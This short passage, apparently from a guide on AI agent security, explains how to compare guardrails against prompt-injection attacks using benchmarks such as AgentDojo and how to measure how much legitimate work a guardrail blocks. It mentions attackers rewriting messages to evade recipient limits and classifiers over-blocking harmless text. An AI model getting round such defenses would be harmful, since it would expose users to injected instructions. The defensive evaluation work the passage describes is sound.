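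Laboratory results are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting losses. A classifier that blocks harmless text in AgentDojo will probably do the same in an office, and a limit on recipients will probably still work when an attacker rewrites the message. To measure how much useful work a guardrail prevents, a company can give the agent 50 of its own typical tasks, first with the guardrail off and then with it on. If the agent completes 45 without it and 36 with it, the guardrail prevents a fifth of the useful work. The trial should include awkward cases, such as a first email from a new customer, because a guardrail is most likely to block those.
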